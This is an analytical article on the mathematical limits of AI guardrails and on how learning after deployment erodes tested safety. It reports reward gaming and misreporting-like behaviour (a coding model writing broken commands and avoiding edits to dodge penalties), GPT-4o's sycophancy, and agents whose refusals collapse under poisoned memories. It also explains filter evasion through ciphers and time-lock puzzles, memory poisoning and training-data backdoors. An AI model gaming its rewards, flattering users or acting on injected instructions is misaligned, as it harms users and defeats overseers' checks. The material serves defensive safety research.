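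The theorem concerns a checker, a program that receives a statement and a proposed proof, and accepts only valid proofs of true statements. Vassilev follows a version of Gödel's argument by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin:

1. A policy forbids certain prompts. There are infinitely many of them, because anyone can lengthen a forbidden prompt by putting harmless text in front of it.
2. Choose a large number *n* and consider the statement "every program that outputs prompt *x* is more than *n* bits long". Only finitely many programs have *n* bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. The statement is therefore true of infinitely many forbidden prompts.
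3. Write a program that searches through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs until the checker accepts a proof of such a statement. The program then outputs that prompt.
4. This search program is short, because writing down *n* takes only about log₂ *n* bits. If the rest of the program takes 10,000 bits and *n* is a million, the total is about 10,020 bits.
5. If the search succeeded, a program of 10,020 bits would have output a prompt that supposedly needs more than a million. The search therefore never succeeds, and the checker cannot prove any of these true statements.

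Vassilev's conclusion that some harmful prompts will evade any policy does not follow. The unprovable statement is about the length of the programs that output a prompt, whereas a guardrail has to decide whether the policy forbids the prompt.

If a policy forbids every prompt containing the word "bomb", the theorem applies, so for large *n* the checker cannot prove the statement about length for any of these prompts. A simple filter still catches them all. The policy may be poor, since people can ask about explosives without using the word, but the theorem is not about how well a policy matches what its writers intended.

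A guard that blocks every prompt is an even simpler counterexample, because nothing harmful gets past it. A proof that something harmful always gets through therefore needs the condition that the guard lets legitimate users do their work, and Vassilev's theorem doesn't include it.

Vassilev also gives a version for real systems, which limit prompt length. One branch of the proof covers the case where short programs can output every forbidden prompt, which makes the statement about length false for all of these prompts. Vassilev counts the checker's failure to prove this false statement as satisfying the theorem, but the theorem requires a true statement that the checker cannot prove.

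The paper is right that nobody can test every possible prompt. Lower-case letters and spaces alone can form about 10¹⁴³ strings of 100 characters. But a rule can cover prompts that nobody has tested, as the word filter does.

The paper appears to have no published rebuttal, but a follow-up that credits Vassilev makes the gap easier to see. In *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, Hasan (2026) considers statements that combine the claim that an AI system's output complies with a policy with the claim that every program able to print the full record of the case is longer than *n* bits. Hasan proves that a sound verifier cannot prove such a statement once *n* is large enough, and concludes that the verifier cannot certify every compliant output.

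The proof depends only on the claim about length. For the warehouse robot with a limit of 6 m/s, a verifier can read the speed from the record and certify it immediately, however long and irregular the rest of the record is. Hasan proposes attaching a proof of compliance to each output. But Hasan's theorem already defines verification as checking proofs, so if its conclusion were right, this remedy would fail too.

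Vassilev's better argument, which doesn't rely on Gödel, is that language is ambiguous. A request to show how people break banks' encryption systems could come from a historian, a student of cryptography or a thief. If all three type the same words, a filter that reads only those words must either refuse the historian or help the thief.

### What changes when the guard has to be useful

Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026) do include a usefulness condition in *The Defense Trilemma*. They consider a filter that rewrites prompts before the model reads them. They prove that it cannot make every prompt safe if it must also leave safe prompts unchanged and give similar prompts similar rewrites, a property mathematicians call continuity.

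Suppose prompts lie on a line from 0 to 1 according to how harmful the model's answers would be, and those below 0.5 count as safe. The filter leaves safe prompts unchanged, including those at 0.49, 0.499 and 0.4999. Because its rewrites cannot jump between nearby prompts, it must also leave the prompt at exactly 0.5 unchanged, which is unsafe. With further assumptions about how steeply the harm rises, Bhatt and colleagues prove that some prompts above 0.5 also remain unsafe after filtering.

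Real guardrails can treat nearly identical prompts differently, so a chatbot may answer one and refuse the other. Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not cover hard blocks, checks on outputs, human review or changes to the model itself. Few complete products rely only on the kind of filter the theorem covers.

A perfect filter is easy to describe if it is allowed to refuse. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026) describes one in which a judge program examines each answer from the model. The filter replaces harmful answers with a fixed safe reply and releases the rest unchanged. No prompt can defeat this filter, provided the judge is always right.

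The hard part is therefore building the judge. A judge that only has to find exact copies of three known secrets in a reply is easy to build, but one that has to predict whether a piece of advice will eventually hurt someone is much harder.

### Harmful prompts that a fast filter cannot detect

Cryptography poses a more serious obstacle to judging prompts. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that some models have harmful prompts that cannot be distinguished from harmless ones by any filter that runs much faster than the model. Shafi Goldwasser, a co-founder of RESI, is a co-author.

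The theorem makes these assumptions:

- The filter runs much faster than the model. Companies usually want this, because a filter as powerful as the model would be expensive and would need checking itself.
- The filter's designers can try prompts on the model, but the filter does not have full access to the model's weights.
- The filter accepts innocent prompts with high probability, so it cannot simply block everything.
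- Innocent prompts vary enough to hide a message in.
- Time-lock puzzles exist. These are puzzles that people can make quickly but can solve only through a long computation that extra processors do not speed up.

Solving the puzzle in the main proof means finding the remainder when *r* raised to the power 2ᵗ is divided by *n*, the product of two secret primes. A solver starts with *r* and squares it *t* times, taking the remainder after each step. The puzzle's maker can use a shortcut because they know the primes.

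Suppose *n* = 7 × 11 = 77, *r* = 2 and *t* = 10. The solver must square ten times to reach the answer, 16. The maker divides 2¹⁰ by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60, which leaves a remainder of 4, and then calculates 2⁴ = 16. With realistic numbers, the solver might need billions of squarings while the maker needs only a few thousand multiplications.

An attack uses the puzzle as follows:

1. The attacker makes a puzzle and encrypts a harmful request, using the solution as the key. The puzzle and the encrypted request together look like random bits.
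2. A text generator normally uses random numbers to choose the words of an innocent prompt. The attacker gives it these bits instead, and the result looks like any other innocent prompt.
3. The filter would have to solve the puzzle to find the request, but it doesn't have time.
4. The model works out which bits produced the words, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and obeys it.

The fourth step requires a very unusual model. Ball and colleagues construct one for the proof and accept that its behaviour may be contrived. They show that some models have this weakness, but not that every model does. Quanta Magazine's headline, *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025), therefore overstates the theorem.

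Ball and colleagues reply that in cryptography, weaknesses that first looked artificial have often led to real attacks. They cite a 2016 theft of more than $60 million from contracts on the Ethereum blockchain.

A much simpler attack based on the same difference in power has already worked on real products. Quanta Magazine reported that Jaiden Fairoze and colleagues disguised forbidden requests by replacing each letter with another, and told the models how to decode them. The filters on Google Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok could not decode the requests, so they let them through, and the models answered. A developer can update the filter to handle this cipher, but an attacker can then look for another task that the model can do and the filter cannot.

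Ball and colleagues also prove a limit on output filters that holds even if the filter runs for longer than the model. For the proof, they define harm so that recognising it requires solving a puzzle that no practical filter could solve. They note that an output filter is trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise. Their example of a harder case is a complex business plan that cuts costs by quietly excluding certain kinds of client.

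Several defences remain possible despite these results. Developers can train the model differently, examine its internal workings or use a filter about as powerful as the model. They can also limit what the model can do. A reference monitor can keep the email assistant out of the contracts folder without interpreting the prompt, and a form with ten fixed requests leaves almost no room to hide a puzzle.

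Ball and colleagues use their theorems to criticise an earlier proposal for Scientist AI to act as a guardrail for more powerful agents. They argue that a guardrail weaker than the agent might miss hidden instructions, and they ask why anyone would use the untrusted agent if the guardrail were equally capable. The bound on dangerous Predictors does not resolve this criticism, because it does not cover adversarial questions.

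### Why no rulebook can approve every safe program

Agents that write and run their own code raise a different problem. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Rice's theorem of 1953 extends this result to any behaviour that some programs have and others do not.

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) applies these ideas to a gatekeeper that reads an agent's programs and decides which may run. The gatekeeper has one rulebook for permitted programs and another for forbidden ones, and it must support each verdict with evidence that a machine can check in finite time. The rulebooks may miss some programs, depending on what the rule requires.

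| Rule | Can evidence identify every violation? | Can evidence clear every compliant program? |
|---|---|---|
| Never perform a forbidden action | Yes | No |
| Never let the output depend on a secret | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |
| Any of these within a fixed time limit | Yes | Yes, but some programs take about the whole time limit to check |

Suppose a program tests the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens a safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists, and Pérez-Acle describes it as an open problem. If the conjecture is false, the gatekeeper will eventually see the safe open. If it is true, the gatekeeper can never prove the program is safe by watching it and would need a proof of the conjecture.

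Better rules cannot remove the gap completely. Pérez-Acle constructs a program that looks for evidence that the rulebook approves it and opens the safe if it finds any. A sound rulebook can never approve this program, because approval would make the program unsafe. The program therefore finds no such evidence and never opens the safe, so the rulebook excludes a program that is safe.

If programs run under a time limit, every question about what they will do can be answered, but the answer may take a long time to compute. A program can run a fast gatekeeper on itself and then do the opposite of what the gatekeeper predicts. A gatekeeper that is right about every program must therefore spend about as long on some programs as it would take to run them.

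A gatekeeper can still be useful without judging every program correctly. It needs a checkable list that includes everything it must allow and nothing it must refuse, and it may reject safe programs that are not on the list. Linux, for example, admits small extensions to the core of the operating system only if it can prove them safe. Pérez-Acle also suggests writing rules that a visible event can satisfy, such as "publish a signed approval before acting", rather than rules about everything a program will never do.

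### Whether self-modification preserves safety

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (June 2026) claims that no algorithm can decide in general whether a safe system will stay safe after it modifies itself. The paper represents self-modification as a procedure that turns each program into its successor. It proves that no algorithm can always tell whether the successor has the same status, safe or unsafe, as the original program.

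The proof applies Rice's theorem to this relationship. It requires, among other conditions, that the procedure makes at least one safe program unsafe and that a successor's behaviour depends only on the current program's behaviour. Ordinary training need not meet the last condition, because two neural networks can behave identically but have different weights, so the same further training can change their behaviour in different ways.

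The theorem covers all programs, including unsafe ones, but the paper concludes that the question is undecidable even for systems already known to be safe. The paper's own example contradicts this. In that example, a program is safe if it answers every possible input, and the modification removes all but one of its answers. This makes every safe program unsafe, so an algorithm that always predicted "unsafe" would be right about every program that was safe before the modification.

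Another example does support the claim. Suppose a program runs a search with no time limit and prints "ready" if the search succeeds. It is harmless either way. An update then makes it open a safe after printing "ready". To predict whether the updated program is harmless, an algorithm must determine whether the search will succeed, and no algorithm can do this for every search.

This limits anyone who must correctly judge every possible update. A company can instead refuse any update it cannot assess. It can also keep the protection outside the part that changes, as the warehouse engineers did when they put the speed limit and brakes beyond the planner's control.

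### Building only from parts already proved safe

*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) gives the main reply to the undecidability results. Rice's theorem concerns arbitrary programs, but designers choose what to build. They can start with a small set of operations that they have proved safe and combine them only in ways that preserve the proof. They can build infinitely many systems with the required property this way, even though no algorithm could identify every safe system that other people might write.

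Melo and colleagues also want every system to finish within a limited number of steps, so that a judge program always has a final answer to check. An earlier version of their paper, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), explains how to ensure this. Each layer of an ordinary neural network does a fixed amount of calculation, so any finite stack of layers finishes. An agent that calls the network repeatedly may run forever unless a counter stops it after a set number of steps.

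When designers combine parts in this way, the whole system still finishes on time, but it may lose other properties that the parts had, so a proof of those properties has to cover the combination. For example, a tool that reads private files and a tool that sends email may each be safe alone, but an agent with both can leak the files.

A finite system may also be impossible to check in practice. Melo and colleagues note that testing every input of *L* bits takes 2ᴸ tests. A computer doing a billion tests a second would need about 40 trillion years to test every 100-bit input, which is about a dozen characters of text. They prefer to run the judge on each answer and substitute a safe reply when necessary, but they accept that defining the judge is the main difficulty.

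Gumbau Mezquita objects that checking one finite machine does not help to check the next, and that no algorithm can certify a safety property across all possible finite machines. This is a good reason not to expect a universal verifier, but designers who use only approved parts and combinations do not need one, because each new version comes with its own proof.

The reply therefore refutes the claim that provably safe AI is impossible. It helps a company that has already trained a general-purpose model much less, because nobody proved the model's answers safe while building it. The company can still surround the model with parts that have been proved safe, such as a fence or a spending limit.

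### Making attacks cost more than they yield

The work of Ball and colleagues is most relevant to companies that put a small filter in front of a powerful chatbot. Their theorem requires a contrived model, but filters are commonly less powerful than the models they guard, and attackers have already exploited this difference. The results on programs matter to companies whose agents run their own code, and give them good reason to use restricted languages, time limits and sandboxes. Vassilev's theorem gives such companies no additional information about their guardrails.

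These theorems don't establish how often a guard fails. In the terms of the strong claim, they can at most rule out ε = 0 against attackers who may submit anything. A guard with one weakness that nobody will ever find and a guard that fails every day are both imperfect, and telling them apart requires measurements such as attack success rates.

Pérez-Acle's simulations show how different the two questions are. Only 1.6% of 2.2 million random programs were unsafe, and tests of 128 steps or more missed none of the unsafe programs that the simulation had identified. Pérez-Acle then wrote a hostile program for each of eight gatekeepers. At every time limit, seven gave the wrong verdict on the program written against them. The eighth, which ran the program for the full time, was always right.

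Vassilev's practical advice deals with this second situation and doesn't depend on the theorem. According to NIST, Vassilev wants to make new attacks too expensive for attackers to find. Under the plan, testers constantly look for new attacks, updates block what they find, and preparations limit the damage and speed up recovery when an attack succeeds.

Suppose that finding an attack on the email assistant costs $50,000 and each victim is worth $200 to the attacker, who therefore needs 250 victims to break even. If the vendor blocks the attack after 100 victims, the attacker loses $30,000. Testing can raise the cost of finding an attack by removing the easiest ones, quick updates can reduce the number of victims, and tighter permissions can make each victim worth less. But if AI tools cut the cost of finding an attack to $5,000, the attacker makes a $15,000 profit from the same 100 victims.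 A defence can therefore become inadequate even if the assistant doesn't change.

This calculation works best against criminals who want money. A government may accept a loss to read one official's email, and someone seeking instructions for a weapon may need only one success. The work an attack requires is also difficult to estimate. There is no formula for it, as there is for breaking encryption keys, so companies have to rely on how long their own testers take to find a harmful prompt.

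## What learning after deployment does to a tested system

Frequent updates can make attacks unprofitable, but each update changes the system the company tested. Some systems also change through ordinary use. How much of the original test evidence still applies depends on which part of the system has changed.

### Four kinds of change

A deployed system can change in four main ways, and a test before release covers something different in each case.

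| What changes | What a test before release still covers |
|---|---|
| **New versions:** the developer replaces the model | The old version, though the developer can repeat the test before releasing the new one |
| **Memory and documents:** the model reads saved notes or files along with each request | The same model with the notes and files it had during the test |
| **Tools and instructions:** someone connects new software or rewrites the standing instructions | The same model with its old tools and instructions |
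| **Weight updates in use:** the system trains on its users' requests and reactions while it serves them | The weights on the day of the test, which the first update replaces |

The distinction between memory and weights matters most when a company needs to remove something harmful. If the harmful material is a document in the system's files, the company can delete it. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) compares removing a harmful pattern from a model's weights to brain surgery, and nobody knows how to do it reliably. The company can return to an earlier set of weights if it kept one, but it loses everything useful the model has learned since.

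### What commercial systems do now

Most large chatbots still combine a frozen model with memory. When ChatGPT recalls a user's name, it is reading stored text. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that praising an answer during a chat does not change the model's weights. In January 2026 the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative wrote that continual learning at scale had not yet reached frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones. There is no public evidence that the leading chatbots have adopted it since.

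Developers do change their models between conversations. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and a change to its standing instructions that the company made late one Sunday night.

Coding tools have gone further. Cursor sells a code editor with its own AI model, Composer. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* how the company collects billions of words and word fragments from users' interactions, converts users' reactions into rewards and adjusts all of the model's weights. It then tests the new version and releases it if the results are good. The cycle takes about five hours. For Tab, its model for suggesting code as people type, Cursor needs only 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect data for the next training step.

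Each version of Composer stays frozen until the next one replaces it, so the model doesn't learn in the middle of a conversation. The developer can still test every version before users get it. But the tests have to fit into a five-hour cycle along with everything else, and expert attackers might need weeks.

Several start-ups want to build AI that keeps learning after deployment. Quartz (2026) reported in June that Engram had raised $98 million and had early partnerships with Microsoft, the note-taking company Notion and the legal AI company Harvey. According to Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, Engram's founders want to put a team's knowledge directly into a model's weights, and they imagine everyone having a model that is always training. AI Engineer's *Enterprise AI memory and agent infrastructure* describes the Microsoft work as a pilot and the Notion and Harvey products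 as still in development. Another start-up, Noeri, announced $110 million in funding in November 2026. Its *The plural of intelligence* advertises AI systems that learn from every task and upgrade their own tools and models.

Researchers have also built models whose weights change as they process text. S&P Global (2026) described a method from Nvidia in which the model keeps training on the text a user gives it. This kind of system would be the hardest to test in advance, because its weights would depend on the text each user supplied.

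### How new training overwrites old behaviour

A neural network often loses old skills when it learns new ones. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and it happens because the same weights contribute to many skills.

Developers measure a model's errors on a set of examples with a number called the loss. The gradient of the loss shows, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased. A training step moves the weights a short distance in the opposite direction:

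new weights = old weights − η × g_task.

Here g_task is the gradient for the new task, and η (the Greek letter eta) sets the size of the step. The formula contains nothing about earlier tasks. If g_safe is the gradient for a set of safety examples, such as harmful requests that the model should refuse, a small step changes the loss on those examples by about

−η × (g_safe · g_task).

The dot product multiplies the matching entries of the two gradients and adds the results. When the sum is negative, training on the new task makes the model worse at refusing.

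In a model with only two weights, g_task might be (3, −2) and g_safe might be (1, 2). Their dot product is 3 − 4 = −1. With η at 0.1, one step reduces the loss on the new task by about 1.3 and increases the loss on the safety examples by about 0.1. The new task could be anything, including medical questions or spreadsheet formulas.

Refusals are vulnerable to later updates because, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out, safety training changes the same weights that those updates will change. The training may also be shallow. *SafeAnchor* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) cites earlier research in which safety training mostly altered the first few words of an answer, so the model learned to begin with a refusal.

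### Refusals weakened by harmless data

In 2023 Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples) could weaken a model's refusals even when the examples contained nothing harmful. Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, saw the same effect in two small open models. Attacks succeeded more often after the models had trained on school maths problems, film reviews or computer code, and more often still if the training data included some harmful examples. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) notes that training on harmless text can still change a model's weights destructively.

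Companies often adapt the same model several times, and Guo and colleagues measured how the damage builds up. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small open model from 2023, on 5,000 examples each from medicine, law and programming, in that order. After each subject they calculated a safety score out of 100, averaging how often the model refused harmful requests, how truthful it was and how free it was of social bias.

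The score fell from 91.4 to 43.6, losing 13.1 points after training on the first subject, 16.8 after the second and 17.9 after the third. Changing the order of the subjects made little difference. Meanwhile, the model's average score on tests of the three subjects rose from 38.2 to 62.7, so a company that tested only those subjects would have considered the project a success.

Forgetting may not be the whole explanation. *RefusalGuard* (2026) tracked the pattern of internal activity associated with refusals in another small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, during fine-tuning on just ten harmful examples. Harmful requests activated this pattern less and less, and the pattern itself shifted, which the paper considers more than ordinary forgetting. Harmful examples train the model directly against refusing, whereas harmless ones disturb refusals by accident, so a method that protects against one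 may not work against the other.

### Protecting refusals during training

Alssum and colleagues borrowed several methods that researchers had developed to stop models forgetting old tasks, and treated safety as the old task.

- **Elastic weight consolidation** penalises changes to the weights that matter most for safety. It adds (λ/2) × Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ,safe)² to the loss, where θᵢ is a weight's current value, θᵢ,safe is its value after safety training, Fᵢ estimates its importance and λ sets the strength of the penalty.
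- **Gradient projection** removes the part of a training step that would increase the loss on stored safety examples. In the two-weight model, it changes g_task from (3, −2) to (3.2, −1.6). The loss on the safety examples then stays about the same, and the loss on the new task still falls by 1.28 instead of 1.3.
- **Replay** mixes stored safety examples into the new training. A version called Dark Experience Replay also stores the scores that the safe model gave to each possible next word, and trains the updated model to reproduce them.

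All of these methods kept attack success rates lower than ordinary fine-tuning did, and Dark Experience Replay gave the best results overall. It requires continued access to its safety training data, which is easy for the original developer but may be impossible for a customer who has only the finished model.

Guo and colleagues combined several of these ideas. SafeAnchor estimates which directions of change in the weights affect safety, keeps new training mostly away from them and tests the model after every subject. If refusals have fallen by more than 5%, it briefly retrains the model on safety examples. The researchers later added finance and science to the sequence, with these safety scores:

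| After training on | Ordinary fine-tuning | With 10% safety examples mixed in | SafeAnchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new subject | 91.4 | 91.4 | 91.4 |
| Medicine | 78.3 | 82.5 | 89.8 |
| Law | 61.5 | 73.8 | 87.1 |
| Programming | 43.6 | 64.8 | 85.2 |
| Finance | 32.7 | 57.2 | 83.4 |
| Science | 24.9 | 50.9 | 81.6 |

SafeAnchor lowers performance only slightly. After training on three subjects, the model averaged 61.4 on them with SafeAnchor, compared with 62.7 with ordinary fine-tuning. When the researchers added automatically generated strings designed to break refusals, the SafeAnchor model refused 78.4% of harmful requests, compared with 31.2% after ordinary fine-tuning.

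So developers can slow the erosion a great deal, at least in small models, but the score still drops by about two points per subject. The system that detects lost refusals and the final safety score both use requests from the same public collection, HarmBench, so protection against other requests may be weaker. Gradient projection has a similar limit in principle, since it protects the stored examples when training steps are small but gives no assurance about a harmful request that resembles none of them.

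Repairing a system's safety afterwards looks harder than preventing the damage. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied models that set themselves coding problems and trained on their own solutions. The models gradually became less safe, although the problems contained nothing explicitly harmful. Safety training at the end raised one model's share of safe responses only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its level before it began training on its own solutions.

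### Training on users' approval

Systems that keep learning after deployment usually learn from what their users like, which causes its own kind of drift. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative gives the example of a coding assistant that refuses a request about a security flaw. The user objects that they are a security professional, and most people who say this are telling the truth. If the system is trained on user satisfaction, it learns that giving in after an objection usually goes well. Over thousands of conversations it refuses less and less, which also benefits the few users who were lying.

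OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update in April 2025 shows how training on approval can go wrong in a real product. OpenAI trains its models by rating their responses with several reward signals and making the higher-rated responses more likely. For this update, it added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT as a signal. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April. The new model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI rewrote the model's instructions late on 27 April to limit the harm, and the next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

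Automated evaluations of OpenAI's update generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, and the company decided to release the update. Its early assessment was that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

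Giving user approval even a small weight in training can make a system favour flattery. In a made-up example, expert reviewers score a frank answer 0.8 for quality and a flattering one 0.7, while users approve of the frank answer 50% of the time and the flattering one 90% of the time. Training on quality alone favours the frank answer, but the flattering one wins once approval counts for more than a fifth of the total reward.

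GPT-4o did not learn while people were using it. OpenAI trained a separate version, tested it and had an older one to go back to. Continual learning would weaken these safeguards. OpenAI needed about two days of use to recognise the problem. A system updated every five hours could have gone through nine more versions in that time, and the engineers would then have had to work out which one to restore.

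Composer's training has produced smaller failures of the same type. Jackson and colleagues originally discarded examples in which the model wrote an invalid command, such as one to read a file, so a failed task containing a broken command never counted against the model. The model learned to write broken commands on tasks where it was likely to fail. Later it began asking users questions instead of making risky edits, because the reward never penalised code it had not written. The team noticed through monitoring that the number of edits was falling, and corrected the reward in both cases.

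### Agents that change while their weights stay frozen

Shao and colleagues use "misevolution" to mean harmful changes in an agent as it improves itself. Some of their most striking results involve no training.

In one experiment, a coding agent built on a large open model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, worked through ordinary software problems for three rounds and wrote summaries of the strategies that had helped. The researchers then asked it for malicious code with and without the summaries. With them, its refusal rate fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share of requests for which it produced working harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. A test before release would have found that the agent refused almost all such requests, and it would still have done so after the three rounds if its memory had been emptied.

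The change can also be sudden. The team put another agent through 100 simulated rounds of customer service and gave it ten test queries after every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable for the first 50 rounds but had collapsed by round 60. According to the records, between those two points the agent had given a refund for an unreasonable request, and the customer had rated it highly. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes the general mechanism, in which agents save interactions that earned good feedback and look up similar ones when they face a new decision. One well-rated refund can therefore influence many later cases.

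To see how widespread this was, Shao and colleagues wrote 40 sets of past experiences in which a shortcut had earned good feedback, and gave them as memories to seven leading models of 2025. In one case, a medical assistant that had earned good feedback for reassuring people told a user who had been shot to breathe deeply. On average, the models made unsafe choices in 71.8% of cases with these memories and in none without them. The researchers designed the experiences to mislead, so the results show that memory can have this effect but not how often it does in practice.

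The researchers also hid malicious code in copies of popular software projects and offered them to agents as possible tools. The most cautious of six models refused only 7.28% of these copies. In another test, a system learned to make three attempts at each coding problem and keep the best one. Its refusal rate for malicious requests then fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, partly because the step that chose between answers tended to select more detailed ones.

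Simple instructions helped in every case but did not solve the problem. Telling the coding agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%. Asking the most cautious model to check whether a project was safe before using it raised its refusal rate from 7.28% to 69.0%. Newer models may do better from the start, but a company would have to test them with realistic memories and tools to find out.

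### Adding up small changes

If each update can do only a little damage, a developer can calculate how much damage many updates could do. Say that tests before release put the chance of failure at no more than 0.0001 per task, and that no update can add more than 0.000001. After *n* updates, the chance of failure is at most

0.0001 + *n* × 0.000001.

After 1,000 updates the limit is 0.0011, eleven times the tested figure. A system that updated every five hours would reach 1,000 updates in about seven months, while one that updated five times a year would take 200 years. The true figure could be much lower, since many updates will reduce failures, but the original test can no longer show that it is below 0.0011.

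This calculation depends entirely on the limit for each update, which is very hard to establish by testing. The most efficient test would be to run the old and new versions on the same tasks and count the tasks that only the new version fails. To show with 99% confidence that this happens on fewer than one task in a million, testers would have to run about 4.6 million tasks without a new failure. To have 99% confidence that all 1,000 updates stay within that limit, they would need about 11.5 million tasks per update, or 11.5 billion in total.

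Testing only the thousandth version would take far fewer tasks. If it completed about 4,200 tasks without a failure, we could say with 99% confidence that it fails on fewer than 0.11% of tasks. A limit on each update is therefore useful only if it comes from something other than testing.

That source would have to be a proof about how the model learns. Suppose an update moves the weights by at most *d*, and the chance of failure changes by at most *K* per unit of distance. One update can then change the chance of failure by at most *K* × *d*. Developers can easily enforce *d* by making updates smaller, but nobody has a useful value of *K* for a large language model, because a tiny change in the weights can completely change the answer to a particular prompt. The value would also have to hold for the worst attacker in the threat model and for every set of weights that later updates might produce.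 The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative lists limits on drift among the theory that is not yet mature.

Experience with earlier updates is a poor substitute for a proof. In the SafeAnchor experiment, ordinary fine-tuning did more damage with the second and third subjects than with the first. The customer service agent showed no warning signs in its first 50 rounds. A developer who estimated the limit from the early results would have been wrong in both cases.

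Checking every version more often can also make the results misleading. If the test questions feed into what the system learns, it may come to recognise tests and behave better in them than elsewhere. In *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, written for the US Department of Defense, Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025) still see no alternative to continued retesting. They call learning in use a form of "internal drift" and say that any declaration of assurance must depend on work to maintain it.

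### Poisoned data and poisoned memory

Everything so far can happen without an attacker, but attackers can also poison the material that a system learns from. A common aim is to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which about 250 poisoned documents were enough to create a backdoor in models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, however much clean data the developers added.

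Clarke and colleagues found that clean data can even strengthen the effect of poisoned data. They told a small open model, Qwen3-8B, to answer only in German, and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The 5,000 lists it wrote contained no German words. But a model's output can contain faint traces of its behavior, and another copy of the same model can learn that behavior from them in training.

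A copy trained only on those 5,000 lists never answered ordinary questions in German. The researchers then added 100,000 clean lists, which the original model had written for people with other names or no name. A copy trained on both sets answered in German 72.0% of the time when the question mentioned Michael, and never when it did not. Training on 20 times as many poisoned lists, with no clean ones, produced German answers at most 4.0% of the time.

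The likely explanation is that the poisoned lists leave two possible causes for the German habit, the number task and the name. Training attributes it mainly to the task, which never comes up in ordinary conversation, so the habit stays invisible. The clean lists contain the same task without the habit, which leaves the name as the only remaining cause. Clarke and colleagues express this in a simple formula for the share of the habit that the new copy shows when it sees the name:

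L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c)).

n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how similar the two kinds are, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent how hard it is for training to link the habit to the task and to the name, respectively. With a = 50 and c = 1,500, the 5,000 poisoned lists alone give about 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean lists raises this to 76%, while adding unrelated data leaves it at 3%. The researchers picked the constants for illustration, so the close match with their 72.0% does not test the formula. However, they did find that replacing all the clean lists with general instructions removed the effect.

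The researchers also tested a more harmful habit, using poisoned examples in which a model cheated on its grading criteria. The examples included a trigger, an instruction whose only stated goal was to pass the grading script. After training on these examples alone, the model gave misaligned answers to 6.7% of general questions under that instruction, compared with 4.3% before training. The figure reached 15.7% when the poisoned examples made up 20% of the data and the rest was the model's own ordinary answers. Under a normal instruction it was 4.5%, so testers who didn't use the trigger would have found almost no sign of the problem.

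These are small models, and the researchers built the poisoned data themselves. They did not try the method on larger models trained in full, or in a product that learns from its users. An outsider who writes to the email assistant would also have a harder time, because they control the incoming messages but not the replies that the assistant learns from. Even so, the result undermines screening each new batch of data before training on it, which is a natural safeguard for continual learning. A batch that does nothing by itself could become harmful when combined with data from months earlier. Anthropic researchers had also shown in October 2026 that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

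Poisoning an agent's memory takes less effort because it involves no training. The customer service agent changed after a single refund and a good rating, and a dishonest customer could arrange both. A stranger's message could lead the email assistant to save a note that the finance director wants contracts sent to an outside address. The assistant might act on the note weeks later, when nobody connects the action to the message.

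Companies can defend a system's notes better than its weights. They can delete notes that turn out to be false, and they can label notes based on outsiders' emails as untrusted, so that a reference monitor treats those notes like the original emails.

### The case for letting systems learn

If a system stops learning once it is deployed, its test results still describe it, but its faults also remain. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* describes the usual routine, in which someone patches the instructions after a mistake and the same kind of mistake eventually comes back. Such a system is often no better on day 500 than on day one. Its training data also contains nothing about software, laws or frauds that have appeared since.

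The argument is strongest for security, because attackers keep learning whether or not the defender does. The investment firm a16z, which has a financial interest in new AI companies, reports a growing belief among researchers that models in adversarial settings need to update their weights after release. If a new kind of attack raised the frozen system's failure rate from 0.0001 to 0.01, the learning system's limit of 0.0011 after 1,000 updates would be about one-ninth of that rate, provided that its updates stopped the attack.

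Some evidence suggests that learning in use improves a product. In trials on users, Jackson and colleagues found that Composer's edits stayed in people's code 2.28% more often after this kind of training, and that dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. They also argue that real users are harder to fool than a simulated test. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, but users trying to get work done complain, and the developers can treat each complaint as a bug report.

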